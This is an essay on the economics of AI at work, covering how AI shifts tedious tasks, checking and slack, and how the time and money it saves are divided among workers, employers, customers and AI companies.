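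The researchers think that AI made people feel less in charge of their work, and so less connected to it. A defender of automation could instead compare AI to a dishwasher, which makes washing up by hand seem more boring but is still worth having. On either reading, the tasks that people still do alone become less appealing after they have used AI for others, which is a problem for jobs in which AI can do only part of the work.

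How people work with AI seems to matter a good deal. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story unaided and then another with ChatGPT 3.5, an old and fairly weak model. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with the AI. Some could only approve or reject what it produced. Others planned the story and left the drafting and editing to the AI, and the rest worked with it throughout.

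The students who could only approve or reject were the least satisfied, and several wrote that they felt removed from the story or were far from proud of it. Their rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. Students in the other two groups reported no such fall and rated several aspects of the process higher than when they had written alone. All three groups took about the same time. An employer might therefore be able to give people the more satisfying version of the work without losing any hours, although writing one story for course credit is very different from writing insurance letters as a job.

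According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (2026), several studies also find that employees consider their work more satisfying and meaningful when they treat AI as a teammate, take part in decisions and remain accountable for the result. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (2026) found that working with AI moderately increased people's engagement by making their work more meaningful and giving them more confidence in their creativity. These findings may be partly because people who already like their jobs are quicker to work closely with AI.

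The most discouraging results are for creative work. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, ran three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain. People felt less motivated and authentic, and more guilty and ashamed, about creative work they had done with AI than about work done without it. They also thought it contained less of their love, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in authenticity. These findings concern tasks that people choose to do for pleasure or pride. They are a good reason not to automate such tasks, but provide little evidence about tedious ones such as invoicing.

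### Rest and practice

Easy tasks may be useful even to people who dislike them. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, the psychotherapist Amy Morin argues that routine tasks give the brain a break, and that people who solve hard problems all day will run out of energy sooner. The same article cites research from the University of Texas at Austin in which every five minutes of low-effort breaks raised productivity by 7.12 per cent. Lunch breaks lowered productivity, apparently because workers lost concentration and had to regain it.

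The Texas research shows that people need breaks, but not whether dull tasks such as data entry are a good way to provide them. Another psychologist in the article, Jessica Watrous, points out that repetitive work can also cause burnout. If filing is valuable because it lets people rest, employers could automate it and give them breaks instead. The argument for keeping dull tasks is strongest where employers would fill the freed time with harder work.

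Easy tasks are also how many beginners learn. A trainee who spends a year reconciling bank statements sees hundreds of ordinary accounts and learns to notice an odd one. If software does the reconciling, the firm still needs people who can deal with the odd accounts but no longer trains them. It could pay trainees to practise on work the software has already done, but a competitor could then hire them, so each firm has reason to leave the training to others.

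Dull tasks can also keep beginners out. In Freund and Mann's simulation, the people who gain most from automation are newcomers who can move into office jobs once a machine does the information processing that had put them off or excluded them. Copying figures for a year may also teach much less than its defenders remember. Firms should worry most about lost practice where the easy and hard tasks use the same skill, as with ordinary and unusual accounts.

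### Watching and checking machines

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several problems of this kind in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who run automated factories and fly automated aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which may be an odd collection of tasks that nobody would have chosen as a job. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Because operators seldom control the plant themselves, they lose the skill to do it, yet they need more skill than before when something unusual goes wrong.

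Not all tending of machines is like this. Fortune (2019) interviewed an Amazon worker whose job was to go in among the warehouse robots, wearing a belt that makes the nearest ones stop, and pick up a fallen toy or clear a traffic jam. She found it nerve-racking at first but got used to it. The job sounds more varied than picking items off a shelf. Riek and Irani describe workers at an automated recycling plant who kept having to repair the machines and help the AI when rain made the bags wet and hard to recognise.

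When AI does the writing, watching it mostly means reading. Suppose it takes six minutes to check a letter, one letter in ten contains an error, and an error that gets through takes someone two hours to sort out. Without checking, sorting out errors would take an average of 12 minutes a letter, so a six-minute check saves time. If the AI improves until only one letter in a hundred is wrong, that average falls to little more than a minute, and the firm should stop checking every letter. With these times, the break-even point is one wrong letter in twenty.

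Better AI therefore removes the need for checking when errors do little harm, but it can make checking duller when errors are serious. If a wrong letter leads to a lawsuit that takes 100 hours of work, checking saves time until the error rate falls below one in a thousand. At that rate, a clerk reads about 100 hours of correct letters for each mistake, and Bainbridge's experiments suggest that she will probably miss it. Firms can avoid this tedium only if a machine can do the checking, which is easier for code, because a programmer can run it, than for a letter that is fluent and wrong.

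The share of cases that a machine handles is also a poor guide to the labour it saves. According to *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organisations, the success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining ones take more work than average. Suppose an office handles 100 cases in 100 hours. Ninety are easy and take 40 minutes each, or 60 hours, and ten are hard and take four hours each. Software that handles all the easy cases automates 90 per cent of the cases but only 60 per cent of the work. If someone then spends ten minutes checking each easy case, the saving drops from 60 hours to 45.

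### Tedious work that moves to other people

The person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who deals with its mistakes. In the example of the letters, the writer spends six minutes on each check, and a colleague spends two hours on each error that gets through. Checking saves the firm time as long as more than one letter in twenty is wrong, but the writer's six dull minutes benefit someone else. If nobody traces the errors back to her, she has good reason to skip the check. People now call the result "workslop", meaning AI output that looks finished but leaves the recipient to find out what is wrong with it. Colleagues also passed each other bad drafts before AI, but those drafts took some effort to write, which limited how many there were. Researchers in Denmark have found that new tasks can also fall on people who do not use AI at all.

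Some of the tedious work moves much further away, to people whom AI developers pay to label data. They might mark the pedestrians in thousands of street photographs or judge which of two answers is better. Riek and Irani write that most AI depends on supply chains of such workers, and Irani has argued elsewhere that technology companies' creative work depends on labellers who get minimal pay, rights and protections. Some labelling now needs lawyers or programmers, who are better paid, but much of it has all the features of tedious work.

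AI can remove more tedious work than it creates, because developers can use a label many times. If 2,000 people each spend 1,000 hours labelling documents, or two million hours in total, and the resulting program saves a million clerks an hour of copying a week, then within two weeks the clerks have saved as much time as the labellers spent. Each further week saves another million hours, but the labellers have only taken on more tedious work, and their wage is their only share of the benefit.

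Customers also take over work, and firms do not pay them for it. At a self-checkout, shoppers have to learn the machine and do the scanning that a cashier used to do. If a practised cashier scans a full basket in two minutes and a customer takes four, the time spent scanning doubles while the shop's payroll shrinks. Customers may not mind, because four minutes of scanning can be better than ten minutes in a queue, and some people would rather not talk to anyone. A shop can find out which its customers prefer if it keeps both kinds of till, but not if it closes the staffed ones. An insurer that accepts claims only through a web form also lacks this evidence.

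Housework has a long record of machines that saved labour without saving much time. Riek and Irani's point about washing machines and rising standards of cleanliness comes from the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), Cowan also showed that the machines changed who did the work. Iron stoves burned less wood than open hearths, so men had less wood to chop, while women used the stoves to cook more elaborate meals. The washing machine made laundry far less exhausting, but it also let middle-class women take on washing that they had once sent out or paid a laundress to do.

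Washing machines made laundry less laborious even when the hours of housework stayed the same. From the 1960s, American women spent less time on housework as more of them took paid jobs and men did somewhat more at home. Riek and Irani compare the earlier pattern, in which machines did not reduce the hours, to widening a road, which attracts more traffic. The same can happen in offices when a manager who can get a report in an hour starts asking for one every week. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 review of research, describes both this possibility and a more hopeful one, that AI gives people more time for creative thinking.

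### Counting the hours

Suppose a report takes ten hours to draft without AI. With AI, the writer spends two hours prompting and three checking the output, and a colleague spends one hour correcting mistakes the writer missed. A manager who counts only the prompting time will conclude that AI saved eight hours. The writer, who also counts the checking, will say five. The firm saved four hours once the colleague's time is included.

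| Work on one report | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Writer drafts | 10 | 0 |
| Writer prompts the AI | 0 | 2 |
| Writer checks the result | 0 | 3 |
| Colleague corrects mistakes | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

Hosanagar and Ahn's students spent 68.6 per cent less time on drafting when they used AI, but only 36.2 per cent less on the whole story, partly because editing took longer. These figures are rough because the students estimated their own times. They had also all written a story without AI first, so practice may explain some of the saving.

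The total hours saved can also differ from the dull hours saved. Suppose the writer found six of the ten hours of drafting dull, and that checking and correcting are dull but prompting is not. The dull hours then fall from six to four. If she enjoys writing and found only three of the ten hours dull, they rise from three to four, even though the report takes four fewer hours. She still has three dull hours, and her colleague has the fourth. If the AI improves until checking takes one hour and the colleague has nothing to correct, the report takes three hours, only one of which is dull.

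## What happens to the time saved

If software cuts the time needed to write a report from ten hours to six, either the writer or her employer could benefit from the four hours saved. The writer could produce more reports or do other tasks. She could take longer breaks without telling anyone, or agree with her employer to go home earlier. If the firm does not want more reports than before, it could employ fewer writers. The time saved per report is the same in every case, but she works less only if she gets the longer breaks or the shorter day.

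Slack, the time people spend at work without working, is the hardest of these to see because the employer still pays for it as working time. Like the phone calls that the claims clerks enjoyed, slack can make a job easier without changing output per hour.

### Who decides

Most employees sell their employer a fixed number of hours, and the employer decides how to fill them. An employee who finishes early usually can't leave early, but she can keep quiet about the spare time, and managers often make this easy. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), 42 per cent of frontline employees who use AI regularly said that it saved them at least a full working day a week, and 66 per cent said that they got little or no guidance on what to do with the time. BCG warns that the saved time "leaks out of the organization", but an employee who can now take an unhurried lunch may value that more than anything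 else the software does.

Even an employer who knows about the spare hours has a reason to fill them with work. Suppose health insurance and training cost $200 a week for each employee. Four people working 40 hours then cost the firm $200 a week less than five people working 32, for the same 160 hours of work, even if pay is proportional to hours. Some firms have tried a four-day week at full pay anyway, but most have not.

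The choice is easier to follow for self-employed people, who set their own hours. Suppose a translator works 40 hours a week and charges $60 for a document that takes her two hours. She earns $30 an hour, or $1,200 a week. With AI, each document takes 90 minutes, so she earns $40 an hour and could make the same $1,200 in 30 hours. An hour off now costs her $40 in lost earnings instead of $30, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she is also better off, and people who are better off usually want more free time as well as more things to buy. This is the income effect. If she works 36 hours, she earns $1,440, taking some of the gain as money and some as time.

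This assumes she can still charge $60 a document. If her competitors use AI too and the price falls to $45, she is back to $30 an hour. She still earns $1,200 for a 40-hour week, but she translates about 27 documents instead of 20, so her customers get the whole gain. If the price falls to $30, she earns $20 an hour and would have to work 60 hours a week to earn the same income.

Higher pay per hour can make people work more, because each hour earns more, or less, because they can earn the same income in fewer hours. But a machine that saves time does not always raise pay per hour. For example, a salaried employee who uses the saved time to write an extra report earns nothing more for it that month. She loses nothing by easing off instead, unless she hopes for a promotion or fears for her job.

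### How many hours people save

Using AI often saves no time. In Epoch AI's survey, workers reported saving time on 37 per cent of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53 per cent of those where it did most or all of it.

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Northeastern University surveyed 20,275 American workers about AI and their hours. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and Time at Work* that 33 per cent use AI at least monthly and save an hour a week or more. The other 67 per cent save less than an hour or nothing. Only 9 per cent of all workers save eight hours or more, but they account for over half of the hours saved.

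The people who save time tend to have good jobs already. Of workers with a graduate degree, 59 per cent save at least an hour a week, compared with 20 per cent of those who finished their education at high school. The share is 74 per cent in information and technology and 20 per cent in hospitality and service work. Time saved also rises with seniority, and senior people usually have more control over their day, so the spare hours go mostly to people who can more easily keep them for themselves.

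Lazer and colleagues recruited people online and weighted the answers to match the population on age, education and other characteristics. Weighting can't correct for the difference between people who fill in online surveys and people who don't, and those who do may be more likely to be heavy computer users. The respondents also estimated their own time savings, and someone who forgets the time she spent checking will overstate the savings.

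The main figures are at least in line with official ones. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of people who had used AI at work in the previous week said it saved them less than an hour, 31 per cent said one to two hours, 15 per cent said three to four, and 15 per cent said more than that. About 60 per cent therefore reported saving an hour or more, compared with 73 per cent of regular users in the Northeastern survey. People overestimate their savings in official surveys too, so the agreement does not show that either figure is right.

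Employers also seem to notice when AI saves time. Of workers who say that almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66 per cent told Lazer and colleagues that their employer has expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people use it. This fits the idea that workers can keep the time they save only while their manager does not know how fast the work has become. But a demanding employer may also push everyone to use AI, in which case the high expectations came first. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right, though either would make it harder for workers to go home early.

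Groundwork Collaborative's *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace* reports that 51 per cent of workers polled thought widespread use of AI at work would benefit only or mostly business owners and executives. The organisation campaigns on economic policy and publicises results that suit its case, and the poll records workers' expectations rather than actual gains.

### When an employer asks for twice the output

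In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, so any time saved was meant to go into more work. He would measure output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

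In early 2025 the average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month. By April 2026 that had slightly more than doubled, to 44.3. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared developers who had taken up the tools with coworkers whose use had not changed in the same month. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. The typical change also got larger, so developers had not met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

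Developers worked somewhat more than before. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Changes per active day rose from about 1.5 to about 2.9. He and colleagues calculate that extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain, so developers used most of the saved time to produce more in nearly the same working month.

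The company's developers produced about three times as many code changes as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to check. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, and the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent as software took over much of the checking. Reviewers seem to have coped with the extra work mostly by reading less closely. Developers did not reverse more changes than before, though reversals are a crude measure of quality and some faults take years to appear.

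The company is an unusually favourable case. It put no limit on spending for AI tools, and programmers have more use for them than most people do. It also measured code, not hours, so its records don't show whether a developer spent the afternoon in meetings or not working at all. The study does establish that an employer who wants the saved time as output can get much of it, although the developers needed ten months to reach the target.

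### When nobody asks

People sometimes fill the time they save with more work, without being told to. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. The company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. beSpacific's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (2026) quotes their Harvard Business Review article, in which they report that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day. AI made doing more seem possible and often enjoyable, and people noticed only later that their workload had grown.

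Employees wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, ran several AI agents at once, or revived tasks they had put off for months, since AI could do them in the background. They kept switching between these tasks to check the results. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Willison (2026) recognises this from his own work and writes that he gets a great deal done, but after an hour or two has almost no mental energy left for the day.

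This is an odd kind of work intensification, because the workers chose it and many liked it. A defender of AI could say that people who revive a neglected project are using the saved time for something they care about, as advocates of automation promised. Ranganathan and Ye reply that the enthusiasm wears off while the extra tasks remain, and that fatigue and poorer decisions may follow. Their account is early and comes from a single company in the industry most enthusiastic about AI, and their eight-month study is too short to show how many of these workers eventually burn out.

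### Two decades of time diaries

The American Time Use Survey, in which each person records one day in 15-minute blocks, provides evidence from more ordinary jobs. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the diaries of 124,385 people outside the technology sector from 2004 to 2023. They had a language model compare the tasks in each occupation with the text of influential AI patents, and ranked occupations by how closely the two matched. They then compared occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of this ranking.

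The more exposed occupations worked longer. The averages behind the differences are 35.2 hours of work and 55.3 hours of leisure a week.

| Comparison | Extra hours of work a week |
|---|---|
| More exposed occupations, 2004 to 2023 | 2.25 |
| The same occupation as its exposure rose | 1.15 |
| More exposed occupations in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, compared with 2022 | 3.75 |
| Jobs in which AI mostly helps the worker | 2.8 |
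| Jobs that suit AI monitoring and can be done remotely, after 2020 | 2.2 |

Leisure fell by about 1.55 hours a week in the first comparison and by 3.85 hours after ChatGPT's release. People spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling, but as much time as before in front of television and other screens.

Jiang and colleagues find support for three reasons why hours rose. One is that if AI makes each hour of work more valuable, the worker and the employer both gain more from an extra hour, as with the translator whose hourly earnings rose. Hours increased most in jobs in which AI helps the worker, and hourly pay in those jobs was also higher, by about 17 per cent across the gap in the ranking.

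AI also makes it easier for employers to check how much effort people put in, and so to reward or demand more. After many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose most in jobs that AI could best monitor. Self-employed people in similar work, whom nobody monitors, showed no such rise, which is good evidence that monitoring explains it.

The third reason is bargaining power. The income effect gives people more time off only if they receive some of the gain. Where employers had to compete hard to keep skilled staff, the rise in hours was 2.9 hours a week smaller, a difference about as large as the average rise. In occupations with weaker bargaining power, the gains went largely to firms and customers, as happened to the translator when the price of a document fell to $45.

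Employees in more exposed jobs also rated their employers lower on Glassdoor, a website for reviewing workplaces, by 0.026 points on a five-point scale for overall satisfaction and about the same for work-life balance. The difference is too small to suggest much unhappiness, but if workers were getting much of the benefit, extra pay and more interesting tools should have raised the ratings.

### Doubts about overwork

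The rise in working hours after ChatGPT is too large to take at face value. In 2023 many people in exposed occupations had not started using AI at work. If a third of workers in those occupations had, and nobody in the less exposed ones, each user would have had to work more than eleven extra hours a week to produce an average difference of 3.75 hours. Managers may have expected more from everyone once some people had the tools, but that could hardly explain the whole gap in a single year.

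Remote work is another possible explanation for the longer hours. Using the same survey, Pabilonia and Vernon (2025) found that before the pandemic, Americans who worked from home did fewer hours of paid work than those on site, but that the difference had largely disappeared by 2023–2024. Many jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI, so an increase in remote workers' hours could be mistaken for an effect of AI. This explains the jump from 2022 to 2023 only if much of the gap closed in that year, but it could account for some of the longer trend.

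Working hours have also shifted within the week. Fortune (2025) reports that employees who could do their jobs remotely worked about 90 minutes less on Fridays in 2024 than in 2019, after allowing for other differences between them, but half an hour more on Wednesdays. Whether they appear to be working more or less therefore depends on which day a researcher looks at.

Working longer hours also doesn't necessarily mean working too much. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only in occupations where people had been working less than 45 hours a week. Someone who goes from 36 hours to 38 at higher pay may be happy with the change. Researchers would have much stronger evidence about overwork if they had asked these people whether they wanted the extra hours.

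### What an experiment found

A randomised trial avoids several of these problems because chance decides who gets the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Some, chosen at random, got Microsoft's Copilot in the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing.

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a normal working week. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Workers who used it saved between two and 3.6 hours, depending on how the researchers define a user and which months they include. They answered about as many messages as before and replied no more slowly. Many people find email tedious, so the trial is good evidence that AI can reduce some tedious work.

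The researchers found no task that the workers did more of with the time saved. Time in meetings, time spent writing and the number of documents completed all stayed the same. Email outside normal hours fell by 0.3 hours a week for workers with access and by 0.8 for regular users, the opposite of what Ranganathan and Ye saw. Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without email.

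"Concentration" may overstate what the software recorded, which was that people were not reading email. They could have been thinking hard, talking to a customer or eating. The trial also didn't measure total working hours, so it can't show whether anyone went home earlier. It does show that access to AI did not visibly add many new tasks within six months.

The researchers think people changed only what they could change alone. A worker can answer email faster without anyone's help, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of the others in it, and few of these workers' close colleagues had Copilot. A worker whose colleagues all have it may benefit much less, since the colleagues can also write more email. The two studies may therefore disagree because Ranganathan and Ye watched people with newer tools in a company where anyone could use them.

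### Time taken as slack

Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. To measure slack, they asked separately how long people were at work and how long they were actually working. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8 per cent fewer hours actually working because of it, or almost an hour and a half in a 36-hour active week. About half of the users saved hardly any time.

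People who saved more time did not report producing more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers kept most of the gain as leisure on the job. Workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, even when their output had not changed. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who saved 10 per cent of their hours reported a gain in satisfaction about 0.4 points larger than people who saved nothing.

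The low correlation between time saved and output could arise even if AI has raised output a good deal. Suppose one worker uses AI to write five reports a week instead of four, in the same hours. She records no time saved and a large rise in output. Her colleague uses AI to write his usual four reports faster and relaxes for a day, so he records a large time saving and no rise in output. In an office with many people of both kinds, time saved and output would not rise together.

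The figures for slack are not quite consistent either. If people had stayed at work as long as before, a 3.8 per cent fall in active hours would have raised the idle share of their day by more than three percentage points, but it rose by 1.3. Either some people went home earlier or the two figures cover different people. Slack is probably an important use of saved time in Korea, where many employees have fixed quotas of work, but it may not be the main one. Workers in Denmark mostly report moving on to other tasks.

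Slack also may not feel like rest. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), which draws on a survey by the polling company Gallup, finds that frequent AI users in the United States spend less time searching for information and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. This suggests that most of them find the remaining work about as tiring as before, and experience neither the relief that advocates of AI promise nor the exhaustion that Willison describes.

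Who sets the quota probably matters more than which software people use. The Korean employees could take slack because their targets had not changed, but the software engineers could not because their employer had doubled theirs. Slack also seems temporary, since an employer who learns how long a task now takes has reason to raise the target at the next review. Workers who want to keep the hours they save would need to have them written into a contract.

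### Working hours since the nineteenth century

Over a century and a half, people have taken a large part of the gain from machines as time off. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that the average full-time worker in 1870 worked about 3,100 hours a year in the United States and 3,300 in Germany. In recent years, the average worker has worked about 1,800 hours in the United States and a little over 1,300 in Germany, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The recent averages include part-time workers, who lower the German figure especially, but full-time workers also gained free Saturdays and several weeks of paid holiday.

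Jiang and colleagues point out that working hours rose when the machines first arrived, as workers moved into factories and employers demanded more production. Hours fell only later, as incomes grew and reformers won shorter hours. On this view, the longer days in AI-exposed jobs may be an early stage. That is a reasonable hope, but the workers of the 1840s waited decades for shorter hours, and many died before getting them.

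Working hours have not kept falling everywhere. They continued to fall in Germany after about 1980, but in the United States average hours have hardly changed since then, although output per hour has roughly doubled. Americans have perhaps taken some of the gain as more pleasant working hours rather than fewer. Biddle and Hamermesh (2026) show in *The Twenty-four Hour Economy or Rolled-up Sidewalks* that paid work in the United States moved steadily out of evenings and nights between 1973 and 2023, and that much of the change is related to rising real incomes. People who can afford to refuse a night shift tend to do so.

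### Keynes's forecast

Keynes predicted that people would work fifteen hours a week by 2030. Average income per person in Britain and the United States has already risen by an amount within the range he forecast, but working hours have not fallen as far as he expected. Averaged over all 52 weeks of the year, German workers put in about 26 hours a week and Americans about 35, and neither figure will be close to fifteen by 2030.

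His defenders can point out that people now start work later and retire for longer. Someone who works 40 hours a week from the age of 22 to 65 and lives to 82 averages about 27 hours a week over her adult life, counted from the age of 18. This is a fair way to count leisure, and it narrows the gap, but 27 hours is still far above his figure. Women also do far more paid work than they did in 1930, so households have not gained as much free time as the figures for individual workers suggest.

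One explanation is that people prefer more things to more time. Keynes partly anticipated this when he distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as food and warmth, from the desire to feel superior to others, which he thought might have no limit. He expected the first kind to matter most, and seems to have underestimated how much the price of some goods, such as a house near a good school, depends on what other buyers can pay.

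The other explanation is that few people have had the choice to work much less. If an hour's pay buys seven times as much as it did in 1930, a worker can earn the income of a 48-hour week in 1930 in about seven hours. Some people would gladly live more modestly and work two days a week, but hardly any employer offers a good job with those hours, and in the United States many workers would lose their health insurance if they went part-time. Hours worked therefore don't show how much free time people would choose if they could give up pay for it at their normal hourly rate.

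## Who receives the money saved

Workers who gain no free time from a machine might still gain some of the money it saves. If the claims office dismisses two clerks, it saves $2,400 a week in wages and pays $1,000 of that to the software's supplier. The remaining $1,400 can go to customers as lower premiums, to the firm's owners as profit, or to the eight clerks who stay as higher pay. The dismissed clerks, who used to earn the $2,400, get none of it.

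| Situation | Software supplier | Customers | Owners | Eight remaining clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers compete hard | $1,000 | $1,400 | $0 | $0 |
| The insurer is a monopoly | $1,000 | $700 | $700 | $0 |
| The clerks have a strong union | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,400 |
| Only one company sells the software | $2,300 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Under strong competition, rival insurers buy the same software and undercut one another until the price of settling a claim has fallen by the full $1.40. A strong union could win the $1,400 for the remaining clerks, which would raise their pay for 320 hours of work from $30 to about $34.40 an hour. If only one company sold the software, it could charge almost $2,400, because the insurer would still save a little by buying it.

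These situations affect one another, because a union can bargain only over money that the firm would otherwise keep. If competition has already forced prices down, the clerks cannot win much unless clerks at rival insurers win the same.

### How much reaches customers

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices or workers as higher pay. Economists mostly study pass-through to prices, which depends on how customers respond to price changes and how many firms have made the same saving.

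The monopolist in the table passes on half. To see why, suppose that the number of claims it handles each week is 3,200 minus 100 for every dollar it charges per claim. Its profit is the margin on each claim multiplied by the number of claims. That profit is zero if the firm charges only what a claim costs, and zero again at $32, when it has no customers left. Because demand is a straight line, profit peaks exactly halfway between the two. When a claim cost $12, the best price was $22, and the firm handled 1,000 claims. Now that a claim costs $10.60, the best price is $21.30, so customers get 70 cents of the $1.40. (The lower price also attracts 70 more claims a week, which the table ignores.)

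If the firm instead loses 3 per cent of its sales for every 1 per cent it adds to the price, its most profitable price is always one and a half times its cost. A saving of $1.40 then lowers the price by $2.10. So a monopoly does not always keep most of the money, and economists have to measure pass-through case by case.

The split may also change over time, with owners gaining first and customers later. If one insurer out of twenty buys the software, its rivals still spend $12 on each claim and the market price barely moves, so the early buyer keeps the $1.40. Once most insurers have the software, the price falls towards $10.60 and any insurer without it loses money. Measuring the split in the first few years will therefore tend to overstate what owners keep in the long run.

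The price also depends on how the supplier charges. The calculation above assumes a fee of $1 for each claim. If the insurer paid a flat $1,000 a week instead, settling one more claim would cost it only $9.60 in wages. Its best price as a monopolist would then be $20.80, and customers would get a cut of $1.20 instead of 70 cents. Charging by use is common in AI. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model processes.

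Workers are also customers, so if every industry passes on its savings, an hour's pay buys more even when no employer gives a raise. But how much people gain from lower prices depends on what they buy, not on how much they lost to automation. For example, if a clerk is replaced by software and makes one claim every ten years, the software saves her $1.40 a decade.

### What customers have gained

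The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep is in the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He estimated that about 2 per cent of the value of new technology in American businesses outside farming became extra profit for the innovators between 1948 and 2001. Innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and competition reduced that share by about a fifth each year. On those figures, an innovator keeps less than 1 per cent of the yearly gain after ten years, and customers receive the rest.

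Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that competition eventually passes on most savings. But it covers all productivity growth, including growth from public research and better schooling, which no firm owned. A company that controls an important product probably keeps more than 2 per cent of what the product is worth. The estimate also treats the public as a single group, so it can't show whether people who lost their jobs to a machine gained more from cheaper goods than they lost in pay.

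Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure users' gain from AI directly in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random. From the share who accepted each amount, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, puts it at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The number of users kept growing after March, but the value per user fell slightly.

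The average valuation is much higher than the typical user's. Half of the users would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less. If everyone valued it at $11, the March total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The 12 per cent who refused even $500 account for nearly half of the average, although the researchers capped their valuations at $500.

Nobody in the survey received money or lost access, and people may answer differently when they do. Each person was also considering giving up AI while others kept it. A programmer who did that would fall behind colleagues, which would not happen if everybody stopped together. Adding up individual answers therefore overstates what users as a group would lose. On the other hand, the $500 cap lowers the estimate, as does the AI built into search engines and other products if people did not consider it.

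Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, and conclude that users get most of the benefit. That comparison leaves out what companies pay for AI, although nearly half of the people in the survey use it for work. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The survey covers only Americans, so users around the world probably still gain more than they and their employers pay. But the ratio is likely much lower than the twelve to one that the consumer figures imply.

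The survey also can't distinguish benefiting from AI from depending on it. Suppose a writer uses AI to finish her reports early and her employer then raises her target, as the software company did with its engineers. She would want more money than before to give up AI, because she could no longer meet the target without it. Her answer would raise the estimate of consumer surplus even though her employer had taken the benefit.

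The time that workers save with AI goes mostly to people with graduate degrees and senior jobs. Encouragingly, though, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how much people valued the tools had no clear link to having a college degree and only a weak link to income. It depended most on how often they used them.

### What AI companies earn and spend

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By the end of October, Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

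Not much of this is profit yet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that it took in $17 billion between July and September and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic blamed computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donations and the shares it gives to staff, it would have made a profit of about 15 per cent of revenue.

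A large part of what customers pay an AI company therefore goes to the owners of data centres and the makers of chips. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Some of the money also leaves the country. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. If the claims office's supplier worked like this, it would pass most of the $1,000 on to others.

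AI companies are also passing some of the gain on to their customers. In its filing, Anthropic attributes about $600 million of lost revenue in the third quarter, or about 3.5 per cent of what it earned, to discounts and price cuts on new models. Competition seems to be limiting what it can charge. Marciniak points out that cheaper computing, smaller models and models that anyone can download have made it easier for new firms to enter the market, though these firms still depend on a few companies for advanced chips and cloud services.

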